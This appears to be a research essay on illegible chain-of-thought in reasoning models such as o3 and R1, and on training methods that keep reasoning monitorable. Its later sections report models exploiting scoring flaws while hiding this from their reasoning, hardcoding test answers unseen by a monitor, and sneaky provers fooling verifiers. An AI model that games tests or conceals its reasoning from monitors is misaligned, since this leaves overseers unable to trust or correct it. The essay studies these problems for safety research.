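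nostalgebraist gave o3 and DeepSeek's R1 the same chemistry question. R1 puzzled over the name of a compound in plain English and wondered whether it had misread it. o3 made some sensible remarks about a double bond, but between them it wrote "Use vantage illusions parted parted vantage Myself overshadow." No account of what "vantage" or "illusions" usually means makes this an instruction that anyone could follow.

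Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) was the main attempt to measure how common such passages are. Jose tested 14 models. R1 made three attempts at each of 100 hard science questions, with the multiple-choice options removed. GPT-4o graded how illegible each reasoning text was, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, and R1 averaged 4.30. QwQ, an Alibaba model, averaged 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's text averaged about 3.3.

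Jose also removed the illegible parts of the reasoning and had models answer from what was left, and accuracy fell. The removed text may have contained part of the solution in a language that only the model understands, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

- **Computation.** Strange tokens may help only by giving the model more passes through its layers, without being part of the reasoning, as Jose suggested in a comment on 1a3orn's post.
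- **Unfamiliar input.** A model trained to write long texts with odd words in them rarely has to continue from one with pieces missing. It may do badly because the edited text is unusual, as Jose also pointed out.
- **Lost fragments.** A passage that a grader calls illegible can still contain a readable number or conclusion, which disappears with the rest.

Replacing the illegible text would be more informative than deleting it. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with its full reasoning and 40% without the illegible parts. If meaningless filler of the same length brings it back to 60%, accuracy depended on the length of those parts rather than their content. If filler leaves it at 40% but a plain-English paraphrase brings it back to 60%, the illegible parts contained information that the paraphraser could recover. Schoen says that paraphrasing illegible sections restored performance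 in some of Jose's cases, so those sections were probably still readable with effort.

Jose's other result also fits poorly with the idea that illegible reasoning is a useful private language. Across 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility was barely related to correctness overall, though more legible reasoning went with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others.

### The problem with the host

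A more basic problem with the R1 results is that the illegible texts may have come from a faulty copy of the model. R1's parameters are public, so many companies run copies of it, and Jose's requests had gone to a host called Targon. The illegible texts did not look like R1's writing to nostalgebraist. They contained strings such as "takeoffwhetherdenumg", which looked like tokens picked almost at random. Faulty copies of the model sometimes produce this kind of text in their answers as well as in their reasoning.

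In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita.

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Texts scoring 7 or more | 20% | None |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No text from Novita scored above 5. The three that scored 5 had faults such as repetition and convoluted chemical names. Jose's paper reported a higher share of highly illegible texts from Targon, 29.4%, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from the published data. The difference between the hosts is large with either figure.

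Jose had recalled that the hosts with readable text were running R1 at reduced numerical precision, which saves memory but can change what a model writes. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts in this comparison used the same reduced precision. The accuracy figures also suggest that Targon's copy was the faulty one. On the questions where Targon's text was least legible, its copy was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Novita's overall error rate was 28.8%, so these questions were harder than average, but difficulty doesn't explain the gap between two copies of the same model.

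Jose called this "pretty convincing" and agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. Jose also said that GPT-4o had rated some legible texts as harder to follow than they were.

Jose maintained that illegible text might help a model reach the right answer, even if it works less well than clear text would. nostalgebraist agreed this was possible, and had meant only that the illegible text was worse than a legible alternative. Jose thinks the results for Qwen models depend less on the host, but isn't confident. The study is currently poor evidence that reinforcement learning made R1 illegible. It isn't evidence either way about o3, which only OpenAI runs.

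### Models after o3

OpenAI's later models kept some of o3's vocabulary. METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max include "marinade" and "illusions". Neither word appears in the two reasoning texts that OpenAI published from GPT-5.2, but two texts are far too few to show that GPT-5.2 doesn't use them. A reader who knew o3's style still found the two texts similar to it.

Such vocabulary is hard to find outside OpenAI's models. nostalgebraist has read reasoning from more than half a dozen other model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Kimi, and found nothing close to o3's. 1a3orn reports the same after looking at hundreds of texts from models such as Ling, MiniMax and DeepSeek. In 2025, Jose named R1 and Grok 4 as models with strange reasoning text, but the claim about R1 is now in doubt.

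Most people see only a summary of a closed model's reasoning. Researchers recently extracted some of the originals using a trick that the companies have since blocked. According to Techno 之王, the summaries sounded more cheerful than the originals, replacing annoyance at a task with excitement about a challenge. A readable summary is therefore not evidence that the original reasoning is readable.

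### Four explanations

The explanations for strange wording make different predictions about what happens when researchers delete the odd words, and about which models should share them.

| Explanation | Effect of deleting the odd words | Models that should share them |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient code | Large loss of accuracy | Those trained under similar costs, if the same savings are open to them |
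| Undirected drift | Loss only where the model has come to rely on them | None, unless they descend from the same training run |
| Leftover habit | Little or no loss | None, unless they descend from the same training run |
| Inherited style | Depends on what the words do | Those that learned from the same texts |

The repetitions are strong evidence against the idea that the odd words are an efficient code, and so are DeepSeek's abbreviations, which saved no tokens. 1a3orn also doubts that a model would build a private code out of near-synonyms such as "robust", "sound" and "clear", since these already differ in meaning in ways the model can use. 1a3orn suggests checking whether the odd words follow Zipf's law of word frequencies, as a working language should. Passing that test would prove little, because Miller showed that random typing follows Zipf's law too.

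**Undirected drift** fits "scoreboard" and "Redwood", which changed gradually with no gain in efficiency. It also fits other companies' models not using o3's words, just as small models trained with different random seeds developed different habits. If deleting these words lowered accuracy, that would not rule drift out, because once "watchers" means the graders, deleting it removes information from the sentence.

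**Leftover habit.** A model can also pick up a useless word because the word happened to appear in successful attempts. Take the earlier example with 4 right attempts out of 16, where each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose "overshadow" has no effect on the answer and appears in half the attempts. If it turns up in 2 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, the scores cancel out:

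2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 ≈ 0

If luck puts it in 3 of the right ones instead, training makes it more likely:

3 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 ≈ 1.7

Luck alone produces only another random walk, because it may push the other way on the next problem. The push is steadier if the word tends to follow something useful. If a model often writes "overshadow" just after identifying a mistake, training rewards both habits together. 1a3orn calls such by-products spandrels and compares them to an athlete's habit of wearing the red socks from a winning match. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls them vestigial, because they may once have been associated with high reward but serve no purpose for the model.

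Meta reported something similar when training its code model CWM, in a passage that Schoen quotes in the comments on 1a3orn's post. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. It could increase again later, after some attempts containing it succeeded, especially on long software tasks. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding results can strengthen gibberish, although the reward normally discourages it.

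A model may write oddly because the texts it learned from were odd. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-5 and its successors partly on o3's reasoning, which would explain why they use "marinade" as o3 does. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the models may instead have a common pretrained ancestor. Some words could come from human writing. One reader of 1a3orn's post took "watchers" for religious language, a natural choice for a writer who imagines someone reading its thoughts. Another thought the word's ordinary meaning was enough to explain its use. Inheritance explains how a habit spreads from model to model, but not how "marinade" became common in o3.

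These explanations can apply to different words, or to the same word at different times. Drift and inheritance best explain "watchers" and "Redwood". The repetitions look more like a leftover habit, which fine-tuning on text in o3's own style could have made worse.

1a3orn considers three further explanations. One is that the model uses odd words to hide its reasoning. People who speak a cant, or secret slang, choose obscure words more often when outsiders are listening, so o3 should have used its odd words most in tests of its honesty, where someone was likely to be checking. But in those tests it wrote "marinade" 6,943 times as often as people do, compared with 8,344 times as often for science questions. The Cognitive Revolution reports that the strange vocabulary also grew faster in training on science questions.

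Another possible explanation is that a burst of filler helps the model get unstuck by pushing its earlier reasoning further back in the text. In one example, o3 repeats itself at length, writes "Ok I'm going insane", steps back and carries on more sensibly. If this explanation is right, deleting the filler should make the model perform somewhat worse, even though the filler means nothing. 1a3orn expects models with tools to need less filler, since using a tool also breaks up the text. Meta's finding suggests the opposite, because its gibberish grew most on software tasks, where models typically use tools. However, that gibberish may have been of a different kind.

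Finally, two habits that each work well alone may interfere with each other, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. 1a3orn would expect this mainly on unusual questions, such as those that combine two hard subjects, and would not expect it to increase much over training. The sharp growth of o3's vocabulary during training therefore needs at least one other cause.

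### What counts as the default

1a3orn, nostalgebraist and Schoen argued about these explanations in forum threads in 2026. Schoen claims that meanings drift under reinforcement learning on answers unless developers act to prevent it, but does not claim that models will invent a new language. Schoen compares reasoning text before safety training to notes jotted on a phone in a shorthand that has changed until only the writer can read it.

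nostalgebraist thinks that reward for correct answers leaves the style of the reasoning largely open, and that messy details of training and the starting model decide how it turns out. If o3's style were the natural result, other companies should have reached it by following simple recipes without worrying about readability. DeepSeek did roughly that with R1-Zero, and nostalgebraist finds its text much easier to read than o3's.

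1a3orn counts only two independent pieces of evidence for truly unfamiliar language: Jose's study and the OpenAI models. The OpenAI models probably influenced one another, so finding the same odd words in five of them is closer to one observation than to five. 1a3orn also considers the use of "watchers" for graders less inventive than what children could quickly make up. Schoen replied that this misdescribes the evidence, which covers several terms whose meanings changed measurably during training.

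All three made concessions. 1a3orn had assumed that the published examples of o3's vocabulary were about one in a thousand, but withdrew this after another commenter pointed to the frequency figures. nostalgebraist accepted that Meta's report is some evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen gibberish. Schoen agreed that the finished o3 is unusually bad and that its identical repetitions almost certainly do nothing, but maintained that other uses of the same words have a function. Neither 1a3orn nor nostalgebraist claims that models will write clear, polite English if left alone.

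Schoen and nostalgebraist could not agree on what the other companies' readable models show. Schoen suspects that their developers trained the reasoning text to be readable, directly or by accident. nostalgebraist objected that this makes the theory impossible to disprove, because an illegible model confirms it and a legible one is assumed to have had some undisclosed training. Schoen had a similar complaint about the other side, which could blame every strange model on a training fault and would have to guess at a new fault each time. Both complaints are fair, because an outsider who doesn't know how a company trained a model can fit its reasoning text to either theory.

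According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic said it stopped directly rewarding reasoning text with Claude 4.5, though it still began training these models on text from earlier ones. Their reasoning stayed readable, which suggested that a good starting point was enough to keep it so. But Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that Anthropic accidentally let graders score reasoning text in later training runs for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The review also covers OpenAI's disclosure that graders could see the reasoning during some training of its recent models.

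These accidents don't prove Schoen right. nostalgebraist points out that graders with no instructions about the reasoning may not have made it any clearer. The best-documented case of direct training on o3's reasoning text is the safety training that apparently made the text worse.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that if a company uses an affected model's reasoning text to start off a new model, the new one could partly inherit misleading habits. Schoen regards messy, jargon-filled reasoning as a better sign than polished prose, since it suggests that nobody trained the text to look good. On that view, readable text may be less informative than odd text, and an outsider can't tell from readability alone whether a model's wording never drifted or training corrected it afterwards.

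## What keeps reasoning text readable to outsiders

Several forces keep human languages understandable to outsiders. Writers accept rules, readers sometimes fail to understand, newcomers have to learn the language, and speakers have to tell listeners something they don't already know. Developers can build a rough counterpart of each into training.

A person checking on a model needs reasoning text that is readable and that reflects what led to the answer. Suppose a model finds the answer to a problem in a leaked file. A tidy derivation that never mentions the file would be easy to read but would give a false account of how the model got the answer. The note "ans in leaked file, copy" is clipped, but it would be far more useful to the person checking because it shows where the answer came from.

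### Rules for wording

Aircraft manufacturers write many of their maintenance manuals in Simplified Technical English, a controlled language, which is a natural language with a restricted vocabulary and grammar. Its dictionary allows around 900 general words, mostly with one meaning and one part of speech each. "Close" is a verb, as in "close the door", and never means "near". "Follow" means "come after", so writers use "obey" when they refer to instructions. An instruction may have at most 20 words, and writers may not string together more than three nouns or drop words to shorten a sentence.

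The rules of Simplified English, a controlled language, forbid much of what makes professional writing opaque, including noun strings like "heart rate monitor alarm limit" and familiar words used in new senses. They also make the text longer. In 1996 Steven Chervak, Colin Drury and James Ouellette reported that Simplified English reduced comprehension errors on aircraft work instructions, especially on difficult ones. The rules make wording easier to read but don't ensure that the content is correct, since an instruction can follow every rule and still give the wrong tyre pressure.

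DeepSeek-AI used a much simpler rule when it trained R1, because R1-Zero had mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula for this language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek-AI added a language score, the share of words in the target language, to the other rewards. If the target is English, a reasoning text of 200 words with 10 in Chinese scores 0.95. Leaving aside the format reward, a correct answer with that text receives 1.95, while a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English receives 1. Correctness therefore matters more, unless every attempt at a problem is correct. In that case, small differences in the language score can have a large effect, as a mild length penalty can.

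The formula measures the share of words that are in English, regardless of their meaning. "Hyacinth lantern" gets a perfect score, and so does o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A model could even raise its score by padding its text with English words, since 10 Chinese words in a text of 400 words lower the score only to 0.975.

DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of the language reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model gradually mixed languages more during training without the reward, but kept to one language throughout with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and made coding scores slightly worse. The company accepted the loss because people find the text easier to read. The reward does not eliminate mixing, since V3.2's English reasoning still contains Chinese words.

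Requiring a model to reason in a particular language seems to reduce accuracy more when the model knows that language less well. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two leading families of reasoning models in several languages. Even the most advanced models often went back to English or reasoned in fragments. Prompts that pushed them to use the user's language made the reasoning more readable but the answers less accurate. Further training on just 100 examples reduced the language mismatch, but accuracy was still reduced. This fits the earlier finding that models solved Hindi puzzles better when they could reason only in the Latin alphabet.

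Rules about what reasoning text says are riskier than rules about the language it uses. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning text. Over the run, signs that the model was exploiting flaws in the scoring rose by 26%, while vocabulary associated with such exploits fell by 61%. The share of exploits that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

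In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned exploits at a roughly constant rate. Under the pressure, it was in the same situation as the thieves in the comparison with secret languages, but it didn't need a secret language because it could leave things out while writing ordinary English.

### A reader who can get lost

People explain more to a listener who seems to be a stranger, and a developer can put a kind of stranger into training. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did so in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A much weaker model, the verifier, judged whether each solution was correct. Training repeated three steps:

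1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model only to get correct answers. People with limited time to check its solutions made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model. As training with the game went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, which shows that a clear but wrong solution can be persuasive.

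The sneaky prover also makes a private code harder to establish. Suppose the helpful prover started ending every correct solution with "marinade", and the verifier learned to accept solutions that ended that way. The sneaky prover could add "marinade" to its wrong solutions, and the verifier would have to learn to ignore the word. When training updated both negotiation bots, they had no such opponent.

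The game therefore favours readable wording and arguments that survive checking. It does not ensure that the text shows how the prover actually reached its answer, which is what a monitor needs. A prover that took its answer from a leaked file could still earn the full reward by writing a clean derivation. The researchers also needed problems that had known answers and were easy enough for a weak verifier to follow.

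The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax". A developer might avoid this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions for weaker readers. Users would get a clear solution, but the original reasoning text would not change. A monitor who saw only the rewritten version would be no better off than someone reading a company's summary of hidden reasoning.

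The multi-listener design mentioned among the earlier predictions is a later relative of the game, and applies the idea to the reasoning itself.

### New learners between rounds

In iterated learning, a limited sample favours regular patterns. Developers can also choose what goes into the sample. DeepSeek-AI did this for R1 by alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows single-attempt accuracy at each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison.

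| Model | Training | 2024 mathematics contest | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples | 59.0% | 66.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 70.7% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning, with rewards for helpfulness and safety | 79.8% | 71.5% |

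The drop in scores from R1-Zero to Dev1 may not be due to readable reasoning, because the two models were trained very differently. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned Dev1 from the pretrained model, so Dev1 had none of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The company attributes the drop to the small number of fine-tuning examples. R1 eventually overtook R1-Zero on the mathematics contest but not on the science questions, and the table doesn't show how much of that remaining gap is due to readability.

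DeepSeek-AI applied the main filter between Dev2 and Dev3. It sampled several attempts at each problem from the model after the first round of reinforcement learning and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. The sampled model had already trained with the language reward, so the reward alone had not made its text readable enough.

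The company then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on these examples and about 200,000 others, which covered subjects such as writing and translation. For some of the others, it prompted a model to reason in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, without technical formatting. Because Dev3 started from the pretrained model, it was a new learner in nearly Kirby's sense and could inherit Dev2's habits only through the examples that passed the filter.

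This keeps the wording readable only where the filter can detect a problem. A strange word in a short English paragraph would get through, and Dev3 would copy it if it were common enough. The filter does little to ensure that the content is true, because a text that conceals a leaked file can also lead to a correct answer. Style can also change after fine-tuning. R1 went through another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, during which DeepSeek-AI kept the language reward.

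### Rewarding informative reasoning

People rarely bother to say what makes no difference to their listeners. Reasoning text can fail in this way if the model would have given the same output whatever it had written. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a problem X, reasoning text Z and output O, it is

I(O; Z | X) = average of log₂ [ P(o | x, z) / P(o | x) ]

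Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" in half its attempts and "no" in the other half. Someone who has seen only the question has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. If each reasoning text determines the answer, the text carries the full bit of information. If the model's answer differs from the text's conclusion one time in ten, the text carries about 0.53 bits. If "yes" and "no" are still equally likely after every text, the text carries no information about the answer.

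Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a monitor needs this quantity to be above zero, but that a value above zero is not enough. The text may carry information in a form the monitor can't extract, as a coded telegram does for a reader without the codebook. The monitor may also draw the wrong conclusion from information it can extract.

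In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Usman Anwar and three colleagues use mutual information as a reward in a separate stage of training. The model makes several attempts at a problem. The training program then calculates how probable each output is after its own reasoning text and after the texts from the other attempts:

reward = ln P(output | own text) − ln [ average of P(output | each text in the group) ]

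The program also divides the result by the length of the output. If a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own text and averages 0.5 across all the texts in the group, the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If it has a probability of 0.9 after every text, the reward is zero. Attempts in the top quarter all count the same, so training concentrates on the least informative texts. No monitor judges the text, so the model gets no feedback about how to fool one.

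The reward alone does not rule out a private code. A model that wrote "hyacinth" before every "yes" and "lantern" before every "no" would convey the full bit. The researchers therefore penalise changes in what the model outputs after a given text, compared with a copy of the model from before this stage. The reward changes only how the model writes its reasoning, and the penalty acts only on the output. The penalty discourages new meanings, much like the fixed listener in Vaduguru and colleagues' picture game. However, if "overshadow" already had some peculiar effect on the model, the penalty would help to preserve it.

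The most relevant experiment for the argument from shortening used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Anwar and colleagues first trained it with a length penalty, which cut its reasoning on hard science questions from an average of 71 sentences to 24. Another language model graded the texts from 0 to 4 for coverage, whether they contained the reasoning needed to reach the output, and for legibility, whether an unaided person could follow them. The researchers combined the grades:

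monitorability = √(coverage × legibility)

The average fell about 8%, from 3.79 to 3.48, with two-thirds of the sentences gone. Training with the informativeness reward then recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On mathematics contest problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the savings.

Removing the penalty on new meanings lowered accuracy on the science questions from 46.6% to 27.4% and made the reasoning nearly four times as long but less monitorable. The informativeness reward was less clearly necessary in this experiment, since simply rewarding the model for each token of reasoning gave competitive results.

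In one example, the compressed model was asked which of ten statements about neural networks is true. It wrote "Statements: many are false" and picked the right one. After the extra training, it went through the alternatives one by one, with notes such as "A false (they handle non-linear)". The notes still leave out articles and verbs, but they are more useful to a reader because they include reasoning steps that the earlier text skipped.

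In a coding experiment on concealed cheating, rewarding length worked much less well than rewarding informativeness. The experiment started with a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests without revealing it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the model was trained to be informative, the monitor caught 37.4%, and the share of solutions that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. A version rewarded only for length wrote about as much, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

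The original model often described a general solution and then wrote a program with the test answers built in. After training for informativeness, its descriptions matched its programs more often, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. The training makes the reasoning text more accurate but does not ensure that its wording is readable, and Anwar and colleagues say that legibility needs separate progress.

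Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answers can also make reasoning text more useful to monitors. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) links this effect mainly to the model settling on a narrower set of reasoning patterns. The gains were negligible when the training problems were too hard, and allowing longer texts in training could reduce the gains even when performance improved. Higher monitorability also often went with answers that drew less on the reasoning text, as measured by the Transformer's attention to those tokens, so a text can be a good guide to an answer that does not depend heavily on it.

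### Work that leaves no text

The comparison with human language is limited because a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, while rules, weak readers and new learners affect only what it writes. Similarly, someone who could multiply 8,734 by 6,892 in their head would leave no working to check, however neat their handwriting.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that this ability improves as pretrained models get better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning text contains. Fine-tuning on another model's readable reasoning is training on model-generated data, so a method that keeps wording clear might also make it easier for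 a model to leave things out. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning text.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that the link with prediction is reliable enough for every leading developer to publish it. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes its results through the same layers repeatedly. Such a design would relax the constraint that makes writing necessary in the first place, because the model could complete more dependent steps before it produced a token.

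The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has found a similar trend in its pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong contestant about 40 minutes, without writing out the steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

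A reward for informative text has little effect on work of this kind. If a model would give a one-token answer with an average probability of 0.99 whatever it wrote first, the reward for even the most informative text would be at most ln(1 / 0.99), or about 0.01.
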